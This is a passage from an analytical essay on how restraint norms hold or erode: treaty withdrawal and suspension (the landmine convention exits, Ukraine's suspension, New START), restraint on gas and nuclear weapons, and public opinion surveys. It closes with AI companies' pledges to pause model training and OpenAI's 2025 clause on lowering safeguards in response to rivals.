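Most security treaties have a withdrawal clause like the one the United States used to leave the INF Treaty. Governments can also suspend some treaties, limit certain duties during an emergency, or end a treaty because another party violated it. These steps are public, unlike Russia's secret missile, but they can affect the underlying norm differently. The hardest recent case is the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines. Its members promised "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, and five European countries left it within two months of one another.

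### The legal routes

A government that withdraws from a treaty ends its own obligations, and the treaty stays in force for the others unless it had only two members. A government that suspends a treaty remains a member but temporarily stops carrying out its obligations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, permits suspension only if the treaty itself does or if one of a few other grounds applies, such as the consent of the other members or a fundamental change of circumstances.

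The Vienna Convention also lets a party suspend or end a treaty in response to another party's "material breach", meaning a serious violation. The United States cited Russia's breach of the INF Treaty to suspend its own obligations during the notice period for its withdrawal. The Convention makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, since otherwise one army's crimes would free its enemy to commit the same ones.

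Derogation is a lawful, temporary suspension of an obligation in an emergency, where the treaty allows it, as human rights treaties typically do. The government must tell the other members which duties it is suspending and why, and may go only as far as the emergency strictly requires. In late 2001 Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 its highest court ruled that the measure was disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners, and the government withdrew the derogation the next year. Because Britain had announced the measure, judges could review it while it was in force, which American judges could not do with the CIA's interrogations.

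| Treaty | Grounds | Notice | Special terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | "Extraordinary events" have jeopardized the country's "supreme interests" | 3 months | No duty to give reasons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Same | 3 months | Must describe the events to the other members and the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Same | 6 months | Must describe the events |
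| INF Treaty (1987) | Same | 6 months | Must describe the events |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Any, with a full explanation | 6 months | No effect during a war in which the country is fighting when the notice expires |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Derogation in a proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation | Immediate notice of each derogation | Cannot touch the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, freedom of thought, or a few other rights; no withdrawal clause |
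| European Convention on Human Rights (1950) | Derogation in war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation | Must keep the Council of Europe informed | Cannot touch the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, or the right to life except for lawful acts of war |

The "supreme interests" formula dates from the 1963 test ban treaty. American negotiators wanted an explicit right to leave in case another country, above all China, began testing. Each government decides for itself whether events are extraordinary and which of its interests are supreme, so the formula is less demanding than it looks. In practice the notice period restrains a government more than the stated grounds do, because it gives other countries a few months to persuade it to stay.

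### Three nuclear treaties

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither Washington nor Moscow could hope to attack first and then block the retaliation. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, following the treaty's withdrawal clause exactly. He cited as extraordinary events the spread of long-range missiles and the efforts of other states and terrorists to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but did not accuse Russia of cheating. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. Moscow responded the day after the exit took effect in June 2002 by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

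North Korea used the notice period more cleverly. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing an American exercise with South Korea and international inspectors' demands. The United States, Britain and Russia publicly questioned whether these counted as extraordinary events. After talks with Washington, North Korea suspended its notice one day before it would have expired. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and needed only the one remaining day. The other members never settled whether it had legally left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. That formally closes part of the loophole, but a government can still learn nuclear technology as a member in good standing and then give three months'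 notice.

Russia could have withdrawn from New START, the 2010 treaty that capped Russian and American deployed long-range nuclear warheads at 1,550 each, on three months' notice. Instead, Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, although the treaty had no suspension clause, and the US government called the step legally invalid. Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped sharing the data Washington used to check them, and inspections had already stopped during the pandemic. Washington then withheld its own data. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no binding agreement, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. For its last three years, each side had been relying on the other's word about the limits, which arms control treaties are meant to make unnecessary.

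### How strong the landmine ban looked

Unlike those three treaties, the landmine ban rested on a belief that the weapon was wrong for everyone. Campaigners and a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries negotiated it outside the UN's usual disarmament talks, where any government could block agreement. They allowed no reservations.

By the measures Schmidt and Sikkink applied to torture, the landmine ban was stronger than the torture ban had been in 2000. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign's annual survey, counted 166 members and only 31 countries outside the treaty. Members had also done the expensive work of complying. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory.

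Even some governments that refused to join the convention limited their production and use of mines. The United States stayed out because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, but Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for years it made no new ones and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. That restraint had begun to weaken before any member left, when the Biden administration agreed in late 2024 to send Ukraine mines that the convention bans.

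### Five withdrawals

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates when the five states submitted their withdrawal notices. Each withdrawal takes effect six months after notice.

| Country | Notice | Exit took effect |
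|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. The convention had always permitted anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The five governments wanted to regain mines that explode when somebody steps on them or trips a wire, which can stop infantry attacking on foot. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines Finland's reversal. It mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States, along with Finland's demographic and economic conditions, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine.

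The ban was also recent in Finland, which joined the treaty only in 2012, so officers who had trained with mines must still have been serving in 2025. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18, and Poland's lower house by 413 to 15. These margins suggest that most politicians in both countries had accepted the ban as a reasonable policy for a Europe at peace, and that it had never become a filter, in Kutz's sense, for them.

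The five governments openly contested the validity of the landmine ban, at least for countries in their position. Their position sounds like a dispute about how to apply the norm, because they said they would still protect civilians and obey the laws of war. But a promise that holds "never under any circumstances" has no room for an exception when the neighbour is dangerous.

Other members reacted mildly. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 that criticized the exits, about one in seven of those that stayed. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members recorded their "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this language was too weak. By then critics had little legal basis for objecting, because the five departing states had followed the treaty's withdrawal article exactly.

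### Ukraine's attempt to suspend

Ukraine could not do the same, because under Article 20 of the convention, a country that is fighting a war when its six months' notice runs out remains a member until the war ends. In June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky's government first spoke of withdrawing. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), the ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself. Parliament agreed. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, 299 of the 334 members present voted in favour and none against.

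In a one-sentence notice to the UN, Ukraine then announced that it had decided "to suspend the operation" of the convention from 17 July 2025, in accordance with the Vienna Convention. The notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), did not mention withdrawal.

The legal case for Ukraine's suspension of the treaty is poor. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb considers the possible grounds. If the right to withdraw includes a lesser right to suspend, then suspension must meet the same conditions as withdrawal and cannot begin until the war is over. Ukraine cannot rely on a breach by Russia, because Russia never joined the treaty. The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

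Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. Kolb is less sure, and thinks one could see Russia's invasion as a fundamental change, since Ukraine may have joined on the assumption that it would never face an enemy free to use mines. But he notes that no international tribunal has ever accepted such a claim under the article, and that Ukraine would have to consult the other members first. The convention's own text seems to decide the question against Ukraine, because Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and the drafters of Article 20 plainly foresaw that a member at war might want to be rid of the ban.

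*States Parties Affirm*, from Norwegian People's Aid, reports that Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the countries that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. In December 2025 the members declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They were much firmer with Ukraine, which was under attack, than with the five countries that withdrew while at peace. This must have frustrated Ukraine, but it was consistent, because a ban that members could suspend whenever they went to war would apply only when nobody needed mines.

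### What has changed by late 2026

Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines, according to the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, as summarized in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The survey also found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, but did not list any of the five countries that left the treaty.

Those five countries are still mostly planning. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland intend to make millions of mines. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that Finland's army wants an initial million for about 100 million euros and hopes production will start in 2028. By October 2026 it had signed no contracts with Finnish manufacturers. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said the army would lay no live mines in peacetime. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają.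 Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that Poland was still consulting possible suppliers in July.

The convention still hinders the states that left it. Finland is buying its mines at home partly because most of its partners remain members and may not make them. Sweden, its closest military partner, interprets the convention strictly, and FOI expects this to complicate joint operations.

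Restraint has also weakened outside the convention. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden administration's limits on American mines. Abramson reports that commanders may now decide where in the world to lay mines that disarm themselves after a time. But no sixth member has left the convention, and Lebanon has joined, bringing the total to 162. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, but the rise came from Myanmar and Syria and was unrelated to the withdrawals.

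### Lithuania's other exits

Lithuania had already become the first country to leave a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. That treaty bans bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, many of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025. Twelve days later the Baltic and Polish ministers made their joint recommendation to leave the landmine treaty. The timing suggests that the first exit made the second easier to propose, though fear of Russia would explain both.

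Lithuania's constitution, adopted soon after independence from the Soviet Union, forbids nuclear weapons on the country's soil, but Lithuania is now reconsidering that ban. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Warns Lithuania Lifting Nuclear Arms Ban Risks Escalation* (2026) reports that parliament voted to lift it on 6 October 2026, in the first of two votes that each need a two-thirds majority. The constitution requires at least three months between the votes, so the second cannot take place before January 2027. Lithuania could host American nuclear bombs without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as several other NATO members already do. But within about two years it has left two weapons bans and begun to undo a third, which is consistent with the view that each exit makes the next one easier.

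### Do exit clauses weaken norms?

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues in a statement published by OHCHR (2025) that agreements like the landmine treaty exist mainly to govern conduct in war, so keeping them in peacetime and leaving when war threatens undermines the whole body of humanitarian law. Customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty, may not keep the ban in force for those that leave. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* doubts that the ban has become custom, because important military powers such as India, Israel and South Korea never accepted it.

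*Exiting Treaties*, by the law professor Laurence Helfer (2005), compares exit clauses to insurance, because a government unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to join, or to accept strict terms, if it knows it can leave. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. West Germany and Italy were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever under terms they had not tried, so the negotiators limited the treaty to 25 years. In 1995, after seeing how it worked, its members made it permanent.

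Helfer also prefers a lawful exit to a secret breach, because other countries can see an exit and respond. The landmine cases support his view, since Sweden has time to work out how to operate beside an army with mines. But he recognizes that if leaving is too easy, governments will leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and their partners will put less effort into it from the start.

In *Damaged Relations*, Averell Schmidt used a dataset of all treaties registered with the UN and found that after a country leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. This may not worry the Baltic states much, since their most important partners are in NATO, and the allies who regret the decision to leave also understand the reason for it.

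In 2001, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled trade agreements with escape clauses, which let a government break a rule temporarily, accept a penalty and then return to compliance. They asked how large the penalty should be. Put simply, let *g* be what a government gains by breaking the rule in a crisis, *k* the penalty for using the clause, and *V* what the agreement is worth to the government in the long run. The government uses the clause when *g* is greater than *k*. Without a clause, it keeps the rule until *g* exceeds *V*, and then the agreement collapses. So *k* should be lower than *V*, or nobody will use the clause, but high enough that governments do not use it for every passing difficulty.

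Derogation from human rights treaties works somewhat like this, with mixed results. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Christopher Fariss found in 2011 that the governments most likely to derogate formally were stable democracies and countries whose courts could hold leaders to account, which had the most to fear from breaking the rules without permission. Eric Neumayer found in 2013 that autocracies tended to violate rights more during declared emergencies, including rights that governments may not suspend even in an emergency. Derogation clauses seem to restrain governments mainly where someone at home can hold them to account.

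The landmine convention does not let states suspend it temporarily, and it is hard to see how it could. Mines are used in wars, so an exception for war would leave nothing of the ban. Its drafters instead made *k* almost infinite once fighting has started. That protects the norm when states are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland could leave because they acted early, while Ukraine had waited too long. Kolb worries that other countries will respond by refusing to join such treaties at all.

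## Restraints that held: poison gas in the Second World War and nuclear weapons since 1945

The ban on poison gas held in Europe through the deadliest war in history, unlike the landmine ban, which five countries gave up because they feared a war. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all had gas, and the first three each faced invasion or defeat at some point. Yet apart from a few small and disputed incidents, none of the four used it in battle in Europe. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But officials considered using gas and nuclear weapons many times, so neither restraint can have rested entirely on what Kutz calls a filter.

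### Why armies withheld gas

German troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, and by the end of the First World War gas had killed roughly 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

In the Second World War, Britain came close to breaking the ban. In 1940 its commanders planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate, and he gave way. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies had not discovered, but one of its leading chemists told Hitler, wrongly, that the Allies probably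 had them too.

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that historians usually give three reasons for the restraint: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the abhorrence lay behind the other two reasons. Armies were unready largely because legal and moral opposition between the wars had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation isn't a sufficient explanation by itself, since Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate.

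Their best evidence comes from the Pacific, where they see no threat of Japanese retaliation and think gas would have been very effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, suggested trying it on the last pockets of Japanese resistance and argued that it was no less humane than flamethrowers. The government did not take up the idea, although it was firebombing Japanese cities at the time.

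The stigma against gas owed much to chance. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned shells filled with gas before anyone had developed one, mostly because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, American and British chemical companies and gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, which frightened the public into wanting a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through an absolute ban on first use, overriding experts who unanimously wanted to treat gas like other weapons. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

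The ban did not protect everyone. The Hague declaration applied only between countries that had signed it, and Price and Tannenwald argue that the stigma became part of how "civilized" nations fought one another. Italy, which gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, said Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Japan used gas repeatedly in China from the late 1930s. Neither victim could retaliate in kind, so deterrence explains these cases as well as the idea that the stigma covered only "civilized" nations. Neither explanation fits the Pacific war well. The United States did not use gas there, although American propaganda often portrayed the Japanese as subhuman.

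Germany murdered Jews with gas while withholding it from the battlefield. At Auschwitz the SS killed about a million people, most of them with the pesticide Zyklon B, and at Treblinka, Sobibor and Belzec it used engine exhaust. The Geneva Protocol covered only war, and the victims were prisoners who could not strike back. A belief among Germany's leaders that gassing people was wrong therefore does not explain the army's restraint.

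### Legro's comparison

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) why the ban on gas survived the war when two other limits on warfare did not. He judged each norm's prewar strength by its specificity (how clear its prohibition was), its durability (how long it had lasted and how it had survived breaches), and its concordance (how widely governments accepted it).

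| Norm | Strength before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety | Strongest. A precise 1936 agreement bound all the main naval powers | Germany abandoned it within months, and the United States did so on the day of Pearl Harbor |
| No first use of gas | Middling. The rule was clear, but Italy had broken it, and Japan and the United States had not ratified it | It held, except in China |
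| No bombing of civilians | Weakest. Governments never adopted the rules that lawyers drafted in 1923 | Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities at first, then stopped doing so in 1940 |

Legro found that military organizational culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how to fight and win, predicted behaviour better than the strength of the norm did. The submarine rules should have lasted longest if norm strength had decided the outcome. But the German navy had built its submarine force to attack trade, and a submarine that surfaces to warn a merchant ship loses its main advantage. The Royal Navy thought in terms of battleships and had little interest in using submarines that way, so it kept to the rules longer. Britain's Bomber Command believed that bombing could win a war almost by itself. No major army believed that about gas. The German army relied on fast attacks,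 and contaminated ground would have slowed its own troops.

Legro's explanation is more compatible with Price's than it looks. An army may dislike gas for practical reasons, but years of public revulsion also gave ambitious officers little reason to build a career on it. Military preferences can also shape norms. According to *Most Humane of All Weapons*, American air officers between the wars adopted the language of sparing civilians to justify the precision bombing they already favoured. This strengthened the norm of sparing civilians but made it more about careful aiming than about how many civilians died. Legro's result is still discouraging for treaty drafters, because the most precise rules failed first, in services that had built their plans around breaking them.

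### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

American leaders had no norm against atomic weapons in 1945. Henry Stimson, who was secretary of war at the time, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other modern explosive. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) examines how this changed, using records of American decisions in three later wars in which the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald distinguishes officials who thought using the bomb was simply wrong from those who saw other people's outrage as a drawback. On Kutz's scale, the second group is close to weak presence, because they gave no weight to the wrongness itself.

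President Truman belonged mainly to the first group. During the Korean War, his Joint Chiefs of Staff argued against using atomic weapons on military grounds, including the small stockpile and the lack of good targets. A State Department officer warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". The Air Force's chief of staff had the largest available conventional bomb dropped on a dam on the Yalu River, but it barely scarred the surface. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Yet in April 1951 Washington authorized its commander in Korea to launch an atomic strike if China made a major air attack from outside the country, so the norm was at most a weighty reason against using the bomb.

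President Eisenhower resented the norm. In March 1953 he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. In May the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China if the Korean peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, and the war ended. Tannenwald argues that the norm bought time by preventing casual use of the bomb, but she acknowledges that Chinese restraint also mattered.

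Eisenhower and Dulles treated the norm against using nuclear weapons as an obstacle while it was growing stronger. Treating a norm as an obstacle is the third of Kutz's signs of decay, so that sign does not show whether a norm is weakening or strengthening.

By the Vietnam War many officials treated nuclear use as out of the question. In 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he could not imagine a case in which they would consider it. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, tried to interest State Department planners in devices that would use a nuclear explosion to propel conventional weapons at the enemy, but the planners objected even to a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. A 1967 White House memo listed low-yield nuclear weapons among seven ways to speed up the war, but called them "virtually unthinkable". The next year the military set up a secret group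 to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

President Nixon had no such scruples. In 1969 his staff planned a huge attack on North Vietnam that included possible nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after mass protests that October. Tannenwald thinks Nixon would probably have used small nuclear weapons if he could have hidden their use, as he hid the bombing of Cambodia.

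Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of using them, "we just don't do things like that". General Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney that they should not even think about it. But Powell writes in his memoir that he had the option studied at Cheney's request, and that the number of weapons needed against a single Iraqi division convinced him they were impractical. The war is also a weak test of the norm because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had developed such good conventional alternatives partly because of the stigma against nuclear weapons. That may be so, but armies also have other reasons to want accurate conventional weapons.

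### Deterrence and reputation

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. It fits the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1950s, when each could devastate the other. But it poorly explains why the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan, or why Britain did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, since neither opponent had nuclear weapons. A defender of deterrence can say that no nuclear power has yet faced a disaster that only nuclear weapons could prevent. Tannenwald's strongest reply is that American leaders in the 1950s considered using them when much less was at stake.

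In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a tradition, and argues that leaders hold back largely because using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. This explanation fits Eisenhower and Nixon better than Truman or McNamara. It also depends on the norm, because using the bomb can damage a country's reputation only if others think it wrong. But a leader who cares only about reputation, unlike one who thinks using the bomb is wrong, will use it once he expects others to forgive him.

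Foreign publics might forgive a leader who used nuclear weapons more readily than officials have assumed. Schwartz (2024) notes that NSC-68, an influential American strategy paper of 1950, predicted that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union would raise more moral doubt in Western Europe than in the United States. He tested the idea with survey experiments in the United States and India, varying which country used the weapon. On Lawfare, he reported that people were no less supportive of a nuclear attack by an ally or partner than of one by their own government, and that between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use even by foreign countries. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

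### What Americans tell pollsters

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the first well-known experiment of this kind for *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Americans read a mock news story about an al Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. When the two were equally likely to succeed, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one only 45 percent, just over half preferred the nuclear strike. Most respondents evidently treated nuclear weapons as undesirable rather than forbidden.

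In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) made the choice more like the one Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and a ground war follows. The president can continue the invasion, in which about 20,000 more Americans would die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by striking the city of Mashhad. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of Iranian civilians it would kill.

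| Strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring the strike to the invasion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67 |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56 |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48 |

The 11-point gap between the first two rows, a rough measure of aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, is small. More people would approve of the nuclear strike after the fact than preferred it. Close to 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it, and Sagan said at Harvard that raising the death toll to two million made no statistically significant difference, as The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported. Older people, Republicans and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to back nuclear use, according to Stanford News (2017).

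Polls about the atomic bombings of Japan had suggested a much stronger taboo. Approval fell from 85 percent in 1945 to 45 percent in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. But people judging the bombings today are not weighing them against the lives of soldiers they might know.

Respondents to a 2025 survey reported by UMass Amherst were asked about rules instead. Of those who wanted limits on nuclear use, 62 percent would allow it only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. As with Dershowitz's audiences and the ticking bomb, people seem to support a strict rule until somebody describes an exception. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans in which even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as expected American troop deaths rose.

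Critics doubt that such answers predict what would happen in a war. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. Washington Monthly argued that foreign policy experts would probably speak out as soon as anyone seriously proposed a nuclear strike, whereas the fictional Joint Chiefs in Sagan and Valentino's scenario offered no opinion. Leaders also have to live with the result, and Truman became reluctant to drop a third bomb after he learned what the first two had done. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of American war games and found that experienced officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a simulation.

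These are good reasons not to read the surveys as forecasts, but they do not show that public opinion is a reliable safeguard. Sagan and Valentino concluded that it was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president in wartime, as the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports. That matters because fear of public outrage stopped Nixon. If the outrage did not come, restraint would depend on what the president and a few advisers believed.

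### Threats and tests since 2022

Tannenwald noted in 1999 that nuclear threats had been growing vaguer. Vladimir Putin reversed this trend when he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He warned outsiders of unprecedented consequences if they interfered, and within days put his nuclear forces on higher alert. That September, as his army retreated, he said he would use every means to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. American officials took the danger seriously and warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences. In November the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. It may have feared an American military response or the loss of Chinese support, or it may have doubted that a few small weapons would win the war. Without Russian records, nobody can say how much the norm contributed.

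In November 2024 Russia widened the conditions under which it says it might use nuclear weapons, adding an attack by a non-nuclear country backed by a nuclear power. That description fits Ukraine, but Russia then struck Dnipro with a conventionally armed Oreshnik missile. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, went to war with Iran in February 2026 and did not use nuclear weapons either. Like the 1991 Gulf War, that war is a weak test of restraint because the attackers had far stronger conventional forces.

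The related restraint on nuclear testing has weakened. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 never took effect, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Governments stopped testing anyway. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, and by the end of 2025 only North Korea had openly tested one since 1998. Russia cancelled its ratification in November 2023. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin told his officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. Governments can prepare test sites without breaking the moratorium, and each will see others' preparations as a reason to continue its own.

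Tannenwald herself has grown less confident in the nuclear taboo. In a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, she asked whether it was vanishing, pointing to new weapons and the decline of arms control. Price was more hopeful about the norm against gas after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had strengthened the norm, because both sides in Syria's civil war denied responsibility and Syria then joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. The Syrian government's denials upheld the norm in public, but international investigators later found that it went on using gas for years, including sarin in April 2017.

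### What the two restraints had in common

Both restraints drew a line that anyone could recognize. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a rule enemies can settle on without negotiating, while "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Cohen found the nuclear line just as simple, because the planners he met cared only whether a nuclear explosion took place. The boundary of torture is much vaguer, which gave the officials who approved it more room to argue. But a simple line also makes whatever falls just short of it look acceptable. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon.

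A breach would also have been obvious, because soldiers notice a gas attack and nobody can hide a nuclear explosion over a battlefield. This made it easier to threaten retaliation, and it meant that a leader like Nixon, who objected only to the consequences, could not avoid them through secrecy. Retaliation was a real danger for the European powers in the Second World War and for Washington and Moscow later, but not in several of the cases Price and Tannenwald rely on. Where the victims could not strike back, the use of gas was much less restrained than the use of nuclear weapons.

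The armed forces' plans did not depend on gas, and at first the same was partly true of nuclear weapons. In 1951 an American research group in Korea found many large targets for atomic weapons but virtually no troops trained to use them on the battlefield. Tannenwald traces this partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Truman had also kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian agency. That changed under Eisenhower, whose strategy relied on using nuclear weapons, and the American stockpile passed 1,000 in 1953. By Legro's reasoning the restraint should then have failed, as the submarine rules did. An important difference is that a submarine captain could sink a merchant ship on his own judgement, whereas American presidents kept the decision to use nuclear weapons largely in their own hands.

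## AI companies' pledges to pause or hold back under competition

Jeffrey Legro found that wartime restraints failed first in the armed services that had built their plans around breaking them. AI companies are in a similar position because their main business is training more powerful models. Since 2023 several have promised to stop that training if their safety measures fall behind. By July 2026 four leading companies had weakened or dropped that promise, some citing their rivals. Yet within three months OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had twice paused training on its most advanced models without waiting for anyone else.

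### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an if-then commitment. The company tests each model for dangerous abilities, and if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

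Anthropic wrote in its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's first framework barred further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy it, so in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms it was acting as a norm entrepreneur. It had some success. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, though a company can publish a framework without promising to pause.

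### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it must still halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may now lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It set itself three conditions:

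- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change;
- its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's.

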